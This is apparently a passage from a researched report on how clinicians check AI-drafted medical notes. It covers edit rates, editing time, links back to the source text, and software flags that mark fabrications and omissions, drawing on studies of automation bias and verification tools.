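The four minimal editors may be the people a hospital should worry about, but the method only counts vocabulary. Changing "5 mg" to "10 mg" leaves the number of everyday and clinical terms the same, so a doctor who corrected only doses could be placed in this group. A clinician needed only 11 note sections to qualify for the analysis, so the group could also include people who had barely used the tool. The researchers set the sorting program to find three groups, and a different setting would have changed the boundaries between them. Differences between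 specialties were not statistically significant, so personal habit remains a likely influence.

Any number of the 175 moderate editors could also be trimming sentences without checking the facts. A supervisor looking for unedited drafts would overlook them because they changed nearly every section.

*A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* reports lighter editing. Therapists reviewed 64 drafts, and the edited notes had a high overlap with the drafts in words and word pairs. Like the edit rate, this overlap would be nearly the same whether a therapist corrected one wrong fact or missed it.

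AI-drafted replies to patients' messages seem to need more work. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they sent. Because clinicians can ignore a draft, the editing figures may leave out the worst ones. The same applies to AI scribes in hospitals where doctors decide note by note whether to use them.

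### Time on the note

Time spent on a note seems a more direct sign of checking than edits, because reading takes time even when the reader changes nothing. But a computer can record only what happens on the screen. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) measured "active editing time" in 14 US emergency departments. They counted from when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the note after the draft appeared until the clinician signed it, excluding periods of more than 60 seconds with no keyboard or mouse activity.

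Editing time would not include reading the whole draft before clicking on it, or sitting still for two minutes to compare it with written notes from the visit. The researchers also excluded notes that had text but an editing time of zero, because they considered that value implausible. If any doctors signed drafts without touching them, the analysis would have left out those notes, which matter most for understanding when checking stops.

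Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the scribe, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 minutes without it. The typical difference within one clinician was 0.17 minutes, too small to distinguish from zero. That is mildly reassuring, because the AI notes should have taken much less time if clinicians had routinely signed drafts without reading them. But the editing time covers the entire note, including sections the scribe did not write, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it clinicians spent checking the draft.

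Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated review time in the Melbourne study rather than measuring it. They assumed that doctors read each draft once at 238 words a minute, the usual adult reading speed, which comes to about 45 seconds for an average draft of 180 words. The estimate includes no time for opening the transcript or trying to recall the visit. Adding typing time brought the total to about 2.3 minutes a note, from which they calculated that the scribe saved average typists 7.1 hours over 248 notes.

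*For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took longer, a mean of 4.5 minutes, to edit each draft. At that rate, the Melbourne doctors would have spent 18.6 hours on review and editing, more than the 17.4 hours the study allows for typing every note by hand. The estimated saving therefore depends on assuming little checking, but this doesn't show that the scribe wasted time, because the products and notes differ.

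None of these studies of clinical notes reports how often reviewers opened the transcript or audio. This would be a useful measure to add, particularly for staff who were not at the visit. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, the software recorded which documents people opened, and these records revealed a difference that the finished essays alone would not have shown.

### Following the same people

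Researchers would need to follow the same reviewers for months to see checking decline. None of the editing studies described here reports individual clinicians' edit rates over time, although several had data covering a year or more. Kashiouris and colleagues extended their follow-up into early 2026, but only to see who still used the scribe. During the main study, the typical user applied it to 16.2% of notes. About a year after deployment, 77.3% of active users were applying it to more than 40%. This increase makes the lack of matching data on their checking more frustrating.

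*User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (2022) comes closest to a record of change, but it covers only a single research session, in which clinicians held a series of mock consultations with an early note-writing system. As the session went on, they took fewer notes by hand and relied more on the system. All of them began as "Post-Call Comparers", but only 35% still worked that way in their last consultation. The others had started watching the draft or adding to it during the call. Fewer handwritten notes would leave a reviewer with less to check the draft against, though watching the draft as it forms might let a clinician catch errors while the patient is still there. Two clinicians checked the generated note by reading it back to the patient, which edit rates would not measure.

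Even a steady fall in a doctor's edit rate could have several explanations. The supplier may have improved the software, or the doctor may have learned to speak in a way that produces better drafts. In interviews by Guo and colleagues, clinicians described naming the body part when a patient pointed, announcing examination findings and summing up the plan aloud at the end. Each habit should reduce the need for edits even if the doctor checks just as carefully. A fall during a busy month with no software update would be more suspicious, but someone would still need to compare a sample of the signed notes with their sources to find out whether more errors were getting through.

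Published editing records are even harder to find outside health care. Social workers and lawyers also sign AI-drafted documents, but the studies here include no comparable figures for how much of the text these professionals change.

### What 1,000 drafts might look like

A simple calculation shows how checking affects the number of errors that reach the record. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts and 53 of them contain one serious error each, matching the 5.3% in the UC Davis pilot. If reviewers check a share *c* of the drafts, and a check finds a share *d* of the errors, then

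errors that pass = 53 × (1 − c × d)

The 70% checking rate and 30% detection rate below are assumptions. The checking rate is close to what regular AI users in the Romanian survey reported, and the detection rate is close to the share of planted errors that physicians caught in AI-drafted message replies.

| Drafts checked | Errors found when checking | Serious errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | about 23 |
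| 100% | 80% | about 11 |
| 70% | 100% | about 16 |
| 70% | 30% | about 42 |
| 100% | 30% | about 37 |

Starting from the first row, checking every draft removes about 12 more errors, while making every existing check perfect removes about seven. If a check finds only 30% of errors, however, checking every draft removes only about five more, and the clinic would gain more by improving the checks. The assumption that a check finds 80% of errors may well be optimistic, since clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues found only about half of the omissions. *For the record* cites a much better result for notes made by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but doctors compose dictated notes themselves.

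The formula assumes that reviewers are as likely to check a draft with a serious error as any other draft. But reviewers who check 70% of all drafts may check more or less than 70% of the faulty ones. Suppose they still detect 80% of the errors in the drafts they check. If they sense which visits were complicated and check 90% of the faulty drafts, about 15 errors pass. If busy, noisy clinics produce both worse recordings and more skipped checks, reviewers might check only half of the faulty drafts, and about 32 errors would pass.

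The clinic's edit rate would show almost none of this. In the first row of the table, reviewers correct about 30 serious errors. If each correction changes three words and the 1,000 notes average 300 words, the corrections change 90 words out of 300,000, or 0.03%. If the clinic's average edit rate were 9% and every reviewer stopped looking for serious errors but kept tidying the prose, the rate would fall to 8.97%.

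## Linking each statement to its source

Making evidence quicker to find can help reviewers catch more errors. A provenance link takes the reader from a statement in the draft to the source passage behind it. A doctor who doubts "amlodipine 5 mg" can click on the words and see what the patient said.

If links cut the time for each check from ten seconds to three (an invented figure), the doctor could check all 40 statements in the chest-tightness note in two minutes instead of nearly seven. More checks would also be worth doing, such as checking when the tightness began, which had an expected benefit of about five seconds. These gains depend on each link leading to the right passage and on the doctor opening it.

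### How software builds the links

The simplest links cite a whole document. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise the records of patients admitted with heart failure. The software listed the notes it had drawn on, with their types and dates, at the foot of each summary. A reader still had to open the right note and find the passage. Physicians valued the references, but one suggestion was to show them when the reader hovered over a statement, to save scrolling to the bottom.

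Other links lead to a sentence or phrase. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) built such links by instructing GPT-4 to summarise a medical note in plain language, then to divide the summary into small claims, and then to match each claim to a passage in the note. When a reader hovers over "an abnormal heart sound" in the summary, the screen highlights the doctor's shorthand for a heart murmur.

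An ambient scribe can link the text of a note to the conversation it came from. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, the user opens the note in a web editor and highlights any doubtful text. The software then highlights the matching part of the transcript, and double-clicking that passage plays the audio. These links can work only as long as the transcript and recording exist.

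A link may not show how the model came to write a statement. In *Traceable Text*, the model writes the summary first and then looks for matching passages, so it can pick the wrong ones. Doctors specialising in clinical informatics checked 159 of these links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. The incorrect links arose largely from fabrications in the summaries.

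Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested whether software-selected passages contain enough information to produce the answer. They asked a model a question about a full document, then asked it again with only the selected passages. When the software selected the most similar tenth of the document, the two answers agreed in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the set of documents. When a model named the supporting sentences, agreement averaged between 53% and 74% across three models, all about two years old.

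Their own method searches for a small set of sentences that still lead the model to the same answer. That answer may be wrong, because a model that misreads a passage once can misread it again.

### How click-to-inspect works

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a tool that shows a summary of a patient's records beside the original notes. Clicking on any sentence in the summary opens the note it came from, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. The software finds the match in four steps:

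1. It converts the note to plain text and splits it into sentences, using line breaks, bullets and dashes as well as punctuation. It doesn't expand abbreviations or correct spelling.
2. A model named all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each sentence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that roughly represents what the sentence is about.
3. The software compares the vector of the summary sentence with the vector of every sentence in the note and chooses the most similar one.
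4. If the similarity is 0.70 or more, the software marks the summary sentence as verified. Otherwise it marks the sentence as unverified, though the reader can still click on it.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the summary sentence's vector was (3, 4). A source sentence with the vector (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, and count as a verified match. A source sentence with the vector (5, 0) would score 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60, and would not count as a match.

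The developers chose 0.70 after clinicians reviewed the quality of the matches, and they say they did not formally validate it. To keep the screen simple, they also chose to show only one source sentence for each summary sentence, even when the summary sentence combines several.

That choice could hide some errors. If a scribe used the same method to search the transcript of the chest-tightness visit, a draft that listed "amlodipine 5 mg" would probably link to the patient's original statement. The doctor would see an exact match and no sign of the daughter's later correction.

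### Why similarity is not proof of support

Suppose the source reads "Patient denies pain down left arm" and the draft reads "Patient reports pain down left arm". The sentences contradict each other, but a similarity score can easily miss this because they share the same subject and most of their words.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model as click-to-inspect to compare three sentences with "Global warming is real." The last column applies the tool's threshold to the paper's scores.

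| Sentence | Similarity | Result at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.81 | Verified |
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.78 | Verified |
| "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real." | 0.72 | Verified |

The negated sentence passes, and the flat contradiction scores higher than the sentence that agrees, because such models learn a word's meaning from the words around it and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) makes the same point with "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which are both about the colour of a horse.

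The same problem seems to occur in medical language. In a small test described in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every model gave higher average similarity scores to sentence pairs that differed by a negation or an antonym than to pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. The researchers considered the sample too small for a significance test.

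Truong and colleagues also used a benchmark in which a model has to match two contrasting questions to the right documents. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, but all-mpnet-base-v2 did so only 8.1% of the time. Extra training on negated and hedged sentences raised this to 40.6%. It also lowered the "hoax" sentence's score to 0.39 and the "not enough evidence" sentence's score to 0.58, both below the threshold. But the retrained model did worse on general tests of document search, which is close to what a link-finding tool does.

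"Verified" in click-to-inspect therefore means only that the note contains a sentence on roughly the same subject. A reader who clicks can still spot the contradiction, because the screen shows "denies" beside "reports", but the label does harm if the reader decides not to click because of it.

### What clinicians thought of click-to-inspect

Parambath and colleagues tested the tool with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians between November 2023 and January 2024. In video sessions of about half an hour, participants read summaries of two invented patients' records and thought aloud. One patient had an ankle injury, and the other had years of outpatient visits to several specialties.

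Participants then completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The mean score was 86.25 (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54), which indicates that they found the tool easy to use. Twenty-two participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at nine or ten out of ten, and six rated it at six or less. Several said they liked being able to check only the statements that mattered to them.

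The study had no comparison interface, so it can't show whether clinicians would prefer this tool to ordinary citations. It also didn't measure how fast or accurately clinicians checked statements, or whether they noticed unsupported ones. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether the links help clinicians find errors. Two of the three authors cofounded Abstractive Health, which developed the tool, and all three own shares in the company.

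### Whether links help people catch errors

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested readers on summaries that contained errors, and their results are the most encouraging evidence for links to the source. They analysed results from 20 people, most of them recruited through a patient and family advisory council. Participants answered questions about medical notes, each shown beside a GPT-4 summary. For four questions, the summary contradicted the note or went beyond it, and participants had links for two of those four.

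With links, participants answered 28 of 40 of these questions correctly (70%), compared with five of 40 (12.5%) without them. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. They were about as confident without links as with them, even though they were usually wrong without them.

Like a doctor who inherits a patient's file, these readers had no memory of the visit. But each question directed them to a part of the summary that contained an error, and a reviewer signing a note has no such guidance. The source notes were also short, typically about 300 words. Thorough checking can take a long time even with so little text. Two physicians validated summaries of about 150 words and their links for the researchers and proposed corrections, typically taking 10 to 25 minutes per summary.

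A second experiment found that visible evidence can also make people accept more errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some students saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the question to where the answer used them, while the others saw the same answers without highlights. Everyone had up to two minutes per question.

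| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Judged correctly when the AI was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students faster and somewhat better at recognising correct answers, but students who saw them accepted about 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students who didn't. The scoring may have exaggerated the gap. If a student ran out of time, the researchers marked the AI's answer as judged "incorrect", which counted as a success when the AI was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably benefited from this rule more often.

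Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve people's judgements overall, because AI answers are usually right. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the figures above imply that highlights would raise the share of correct judgements from 78.5% to 83.0%, mainly because people would reject fewer correct answers. But people would also accept more wrong answers, about 23 instead of 14. For someone approving medical notes, the harm from those extra errors could outweigh the overall improvement.

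The two experiments' results may differ because the errors were in different places. In *Traceable Text*, opening a link could reveal that the note contradicted the summary. In the highlighting experiment, the highlighted facts were often genuine and the mistake was elsewhere. For example, one answer used the right numbers but gave 17 times 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. A link to the patient's first statement about amlodipine would mislead a doctor in the same way, because the quotation is real and the correction is elsewhere.

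### Whether links save time or change behaviour

In the heart-failure study, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had only the full record for some patients, and the record plus an AI summary with references for the others. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, all eight said they would likely use the summaries in practice, and seven said the summaries would save them time.

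Physicians answered 86.7% of questions correctly when they had access to a summary and 88.1% when they didn't. Verma and colleagues also compared answers by which source physicians used, and found 88.0% accuracy with the summary and 86.4% with the record alone. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison by access is more reliable, because physicians chose when to use the summary and may have used it for easier questions.

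When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They were more cautious about some topics, relying on it alone for 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug. The study can't show what the references contributed, because every summary had them.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. Charts of the patient's data appeared beside the sentences they supported, so the physicians could see the evidence without clicking. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no safety-critical problems.

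They did not think the tool saved time. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant no change from writing the report by hand, they rated time savings at 4.79 on average and the ease of finding information at 5.08, both close to no change. Nobody timed the reviews, so the time rating reflects their impression.

Zhang and colleagues think review took as long as writing because physicians remain responsible for the report and so feel obliged to check everything. The pilot didn't measure how much they checked, and it had no version without charts. But if the explanation is right, the lack of time savings is partly good news, because the physicians were still checking.

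In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked whether more detailed evidence changes what people do. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, and could ask a chatbot about the four papers behind the texts. With the ordinary interface, clicking a highlighted part of the chatbot's answer showed the exact source passage. The PaperTrail interface divided the answer into claims, matched them to claims in the papers and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out.

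| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI text (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly reduced participants' trust, but they did not edit the text significantly more. They also found the system less usable. Some called it cluttered, and it took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

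This doesn't prove that the participants ignored their doubts. Editing is a poor measure of checking, and one participant reported asking questions to verify the chatbot's accuracy but making no edits. The researchers did not count how many errors anyone found. PaperTrail attached its evidence to the chatbot's answers, not to the text participants were editing, so using it took an extra step. Both interfaces had source links, so the experiment can't show how links compare with no links.

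### Fabrications and omissions

How much a link helps probably depends on the kind of error. The table shows what a reader would likely see for each of five kinds. It is based on how links work, because none of these experiments compared all five.

| Error in the draft | What the reader sees on opening the link |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | A passage that doesn't support the statement, or no link at all |
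| Altered detail | The correct figure, unless the wrong one also appears in the source |
| Wrong attribution | The right words, but perhaps not who said them or about whom |
| Uncertainty turned into fact | The speaker's original "maybe", but perhaps not a later change of mind |
| Omission | Nothing, because there is no statement to click on |

Links help most with fabrications, because the reviewer can often see that the closest passage the software found doesn't support the statement, without searching the whole source. For example, if a draft recorded an aspirin allergy, the link might lead to the doctor's question about allergies and an inaudible reply. The reviewer would still need to look further if the software had picked the wrong passage.

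Links help much less with omissions and can distract readers from them, as an example from the highlighting experiment shows. One question was how many field goals an American football player had kicked in the last quarter of a game. The AI answered "two" and highlighted two field goals in the passage, but it missed a third. Students accepted the answer, perhaps because everything highlighted was correct.

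Some designs also link in the other direction. In *Traceable Text*, readers can hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers, and they then have to decide which unhighlighted passages matter. Having the source open is not enough to catch omissions. The clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues spent about eight seconds per source sentence and still found only half of them.

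Links could even make omissions harder to find. A doctor who scrolls through a transcript looking for a dose may come across a symptom that the draft left out, but a link would take the doctor straight to the dose. Kambhamettu and colleagues raise a related concern that an easy index to the source could discourage people from reading all of it.

### How often staff open the links

A brief search found no published log of how often clinicians open source links in their daily work, though one may exist. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, reports that all six organisations in a survey of Abridge's nursing tool were using its source links. The survey covered nine people, and an organisation can count as using the links even if its nurses seldom open them.

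Providing sources does not ensure that people open them. Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, when 88% of the AI summaries in their Google results cited at least three sources. According to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*, they clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with such summaries. This figure is not an estimate for clinicians, who have far more reason to check a medical note than most people have to check a search result.

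The design of the links may affect how much people use them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) compared four ways of presenting sources in an AI search tool with 394 participants, and found that people hovered over sources much more when the design made them highly visible. Hovering does not show that people read the source or compared it with the answer. In the PaperTrail experiment, participants clicked on evidence an average of 12.5 times with the detailed interface and 8.3 times with ordinary links, but the difference was not statistically significant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that extra clicks could mean either closer checking or confusion about a complicated screen.

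Suppliers could collect much better data, because their software can record each time a user opens a link. The most useful log would show which statements reviewers checked, how long they kept the source passage open and whether they then corrected the draft. If a hospital also planted errors in test drafts, such as a wrong dose, it could see whether reviewers who missed an error had opened the link.

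## Flagging passages that may be wrong or missing

A provenance link helps only after the reviewer has picked a statement to check. A flag helps the reviewer choose, by marking a passage that software has rated as doubtful. If the flags were accurate, a doctor with two minutes to check 40 statements could spend that time on the few most likely to be wrong. But the software also flags some correct text (false alarms) and misses some errors.

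Two kinds of software flag passages that may be wrong or missing. One uses the uncertainty of the model that wrote the note, and the other has a second model compare the note with its source.

| | The writing model's own uncertainty | A second model |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | Probabilities calculated while writing, or several versions of the same text | The finished draft and the source |
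| What it marks | Words or statements with a low score | Statements the source doesn't seem to support, and facts the draft seems to lack |
| Where it fails | Wrong text with a high score, and anything missing from the text | Errors already in the source, and passages the second model misreads |

### Flags from the model's own uncertainty

A speech-recognition system can give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a threshold, and the screen underlines every word that scores below it. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the scores of nine systems on 90 three-minute English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, about half the flagged words were correct and about half the wrong words had no flag.

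The average figures for Whisper, a widely used system, imply that a transcript with 40 wrong words would have flags on about 22 of them and on about 23 correct words. The other 18 wrong words would have no flag. Raising the threshold would catch more errors but also flag more correct words, because correct and incorrect words often get similar scores.

The systems also skipped 7,489 words. A skipped word has no score, so if the software drops "no" from "no pain down the left arm", it has nothing to underline.

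Language models also calculate probabilities as they write. A low probability can signal a doubtful fact, but it can also mean that several phrasings would have worked equally well. Another method is to have the model write the text several times and compare the versions. Suppose a scribe drafts the chest-tightness note five times. If three drafts give 5 mg of amlodipine and two give 10 mg, the software can flag the dose. If all five give 5 mg, which is the wrong dose, the software raises no flag. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate uncertainty for short stretches of text, reports that measured uncertainty is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time.

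These methods don't need the source, so they can run after the recording is gone. But without the source, they can't establish whether the patient said something or flag a fact that the draft leaves out.

### Flags from a second model

A second model can judge whether the source supports each statement in the draft, or whether each sentence in the source matters and the draft covers it. CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built for medical summaries, does both. It puts each question to a model five times and averages the answers. It then marks doubtful summary sentences in red and, in blue, source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. The researchers set the thresholds for flagging on documents with known errors, aiming for no more than 15% of documents to contain an unflagged fabrication.

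In summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, CARE flagged 13.7% of sentences, including 87.5% of the fabricated ones. Only about 4.4% of sentences were fabricated, so on these averages roughly seven in ten flags were false alarms. Checking for omissions required more reading, because CARE marked 29.3% of the source sentences in the conversations. In the long records behind hospital discharge summaries it marked 65.7%, which would save a reviewer little time.

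Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, tried to shorten the list by training software on 5,000 past hospital admissions to learn which sentences clinicians tended to carry from the notes into their summaries. For a new admission, the software ranks every sentence, has a language model check the top 100 against the AI-written summary, and flags those the summary doesn't cover. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

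Two clinicians reviewed the method's ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the flags as meaningful omissions, but both confirmed only 28.4%. No checker can satisfy all clinicians when they disagree this often about what belongs in a summary. The method may also repeat past omissions, since it would give a low rank to any kind of fact that clinicians have usually left out.

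Many false alarms are mistakes by the checker. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examines 606 flags that an automated checker raised on answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 marked real fabrications and 235 were errors by the checker. The rest came from differences between guidelines or between versions of the same guideline.

A checker that compares the draft with the transcript can't find errors in the transcript itself. If speech recognition turns one drug's name into another's, the draft and the transcript will agree. A low confidence score on that word might still prompt the reviewer to question it, so the two kinds of flag can complement each other.

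Some suppliers already offer a second checker, such as Heidi Verify from Heidi, which sells an ambient scribe. According to Acallar (2026), a writer for the company, the user clicks "Verify" and the software compares the note with the transcript and clinical context, then flags possible discrepancies. The panel carries the caution "Analysis may not be 100% accurate. Review results carefully." The company's page gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The check runs only when the user asks for it, so a hurried reviewer could easily skip it.

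### The omission benchmark

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a test of whether AI checkers can find omissions. They needed notes with a known fact missing, but ordinary clinician-written notes already lacked many facts. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, then repaired the clinician's note until it contained the important ones. They then made copies of the repaired note with one error each. This produced 500 pairs. The copy lacked a fact in 298 of them and had added or altered content in the other 202. They left five pairs out of the main analysis.

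The eight checker designs covered every combination of three choices:

- whether the instructions asked only if the note's statements were supported, or also if anything important was missing
- whether the model answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether the researchers asked it once or eight times

Fox and colleagues first measured paired discrimination, which is how often a checker scores the flawed copy below the complete note:

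paired discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

A checker that guessed would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The design that did best on omissions rated the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and rated both notes the same in 41%, which gives about 0.63 when ties count as half.

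In practice, a checker never has the complete note for comparison. When the best design judged notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other designs flagged over 40% of notes with omissions but also about 32% of complete notes. Composo's own checker did no better on omissions, with a paired score of 0.52.

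Neither rewording the instructions nor having software rewrite them automatically helped much. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text to examine. A model can search the transcript for "aspirin allergy" and fail to find it, but when asked "is anything missing?" it has nothing specific to search for.

### Listing the facts first

The remedy is to break that open question into many small ones. The software first lists the facts in the transcript, such as "amlodipine box labelled 10 mg" and "father had a heart attack at 60", then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method.

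| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | One model call lists the facts without seeing the note. Later calls grade their importance and look for each in the note | One call, with room for long reasoning, lists the facts and checks them |
| When it flags a note | Any critical fact is absent | At least two of three runs score the note below 10 out of 10 |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
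| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer sees | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation from the transcript | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The version with separate steps works only because it acts on individual facts. Averaging the results hides a missing fact, since one among about 38 barely changes the overall score. Flags on individual facts also give the reviewer something specific to check, while a reviewer who sees only a score of 9 would have to reread the whole note.

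The separate steps and the single prompt both rarely flagged a fact missing from one part of the note if it appeared in another, as with a drug mentioned only in the plan. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The separate steps were also worse than ordinary checkers at detecting added or altered content, so a hospital using them would need another checker for fabrications.

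The benchmark may favour the remedy, because the researchers also used fact lists to build it. There is some evidence against this. A simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well in paired comparisons. A physician who didn't know which checker had produced which answer also agreed with the separate-step checker in all ten disagreements examined, although this physician was one of the authors.

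The rates didn't carry over to real drafts. On 261 notes from the three-scribe census, the separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the census's strict panel had rejected. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes and have people determine which of those notes were complete.

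### What flags do to readers' checking

A checker's detection rate matters only if people act on its flags. Kuhn and colleagues had 36 people correct German transcripts while the recordings played, and they could not replay them. Each person worked under three conditions: no words underlined, about 4% underlined, and 13% to 21% underlined.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses a model's word probabilities to estimate which claims in generated text are likely to be wrong. It lists the most doubtful claims first and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people used it to check AI-written biographies and explanations of events or science, and could make only five checks per text. The researchers compared it with a plain display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

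*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that breaks a summary into claims and colours each one according to whether the sources support it, contradict it or offer too little evidence. Readers can go straight to the doubtful claims and see the relevant passages. Eighteen people answered questions about summaries of 60 documents, with the documents shown either in a list or arranged by their relation to the summary.

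The table sets these results beside the preliminary study of CARE, in which clinicians looked for omissions with and without flags.

| Study | Comparison | Errors found | Time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Few or many words underlined, against none | Word errors cut by 48% or 45%, against 47% | Set by the recording | About half of flags, in the separate test of nine systems |
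| Mei and colleagues | Ranked claims against sentence labels | 72.5% of checked claims judged correctly, against 62.5% (not significant) | 22.3 minutes against 28.8 | 0.13 of five checks spent on sound claims, against 1.75 |
| Xu and colleagues | Documents arranged by the summary, against a list | No significant overall difference for contradicted or unsupported claims | 8.2 minutes against 12.3, for all ten questions | Not measured |
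| Bedi and colleagues | Flags against no flags | Clinicians found 60.3% of omissions, against 50.4% | No increase | Not measured in the clinician comparison |

Underlining possible errors didn't help people correct transcripts, and several said they came to ignore it. The systems date from early 2025 or before, and a better confidence score might help. Correcting speech live is also harder than checking a finished transcript.

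Mei and colleagues show that a short, ranked list can save time and reduce wasted checks. But both displays they tested had flags, so the experiment can't show whether flags are better than no flags. They also chose texts with a fair number of errors. In clinical drafts with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

The visual tool showed the same coloured claims in every condition, so its results reflect how the documents were arranged, not the effect of the flags. The gains came mainly on questions about topics and relevance. The arrangement might therefore help someone notice that a summary omits a whole subject, but there is little reason to expect it to help them find more contradictions.

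The CARE study is the closest to checking a medical draft, and its result is encouraging, but it was small and its three clinicians were co-authors. Bedi and colleagues also report that "assisted" coverage of omissions rose to 79.0%. That figure appears to include omissions marked on the screen as well as those the clinicians identified. If so, clinicians failed to act on nearly a fifth of all omissions even though the software had marked them.

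Other experiments suggest that highlighting can make people more cautious without improving their judgment. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which marking uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports that people who saw uncertainty highlighted were less likely to adopt an AI's numerical estimate outright, but cautions that results on one task may not hold for another.

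People may like having likely errors highlighted. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants found answers easier to check when colours showed how factual each part was likely to be, and they trusted the model more. Those who had missed the errors in a plain answer trusted it less after seeing the colours, which suggests that they learned something from them. But these ratings don't show how many errors people would catch.

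### Whether readers treat unflagged text as safe

Flags could do harm if reviewers stop checking unmarked text. Several U-Lens users described doing this. One said of errors in unmarked sentences, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to reading unmarked text less carefully. A third looked for problems outside the marked passages only when not in a hurry, which suggests that staff in a busy clinic might not look.

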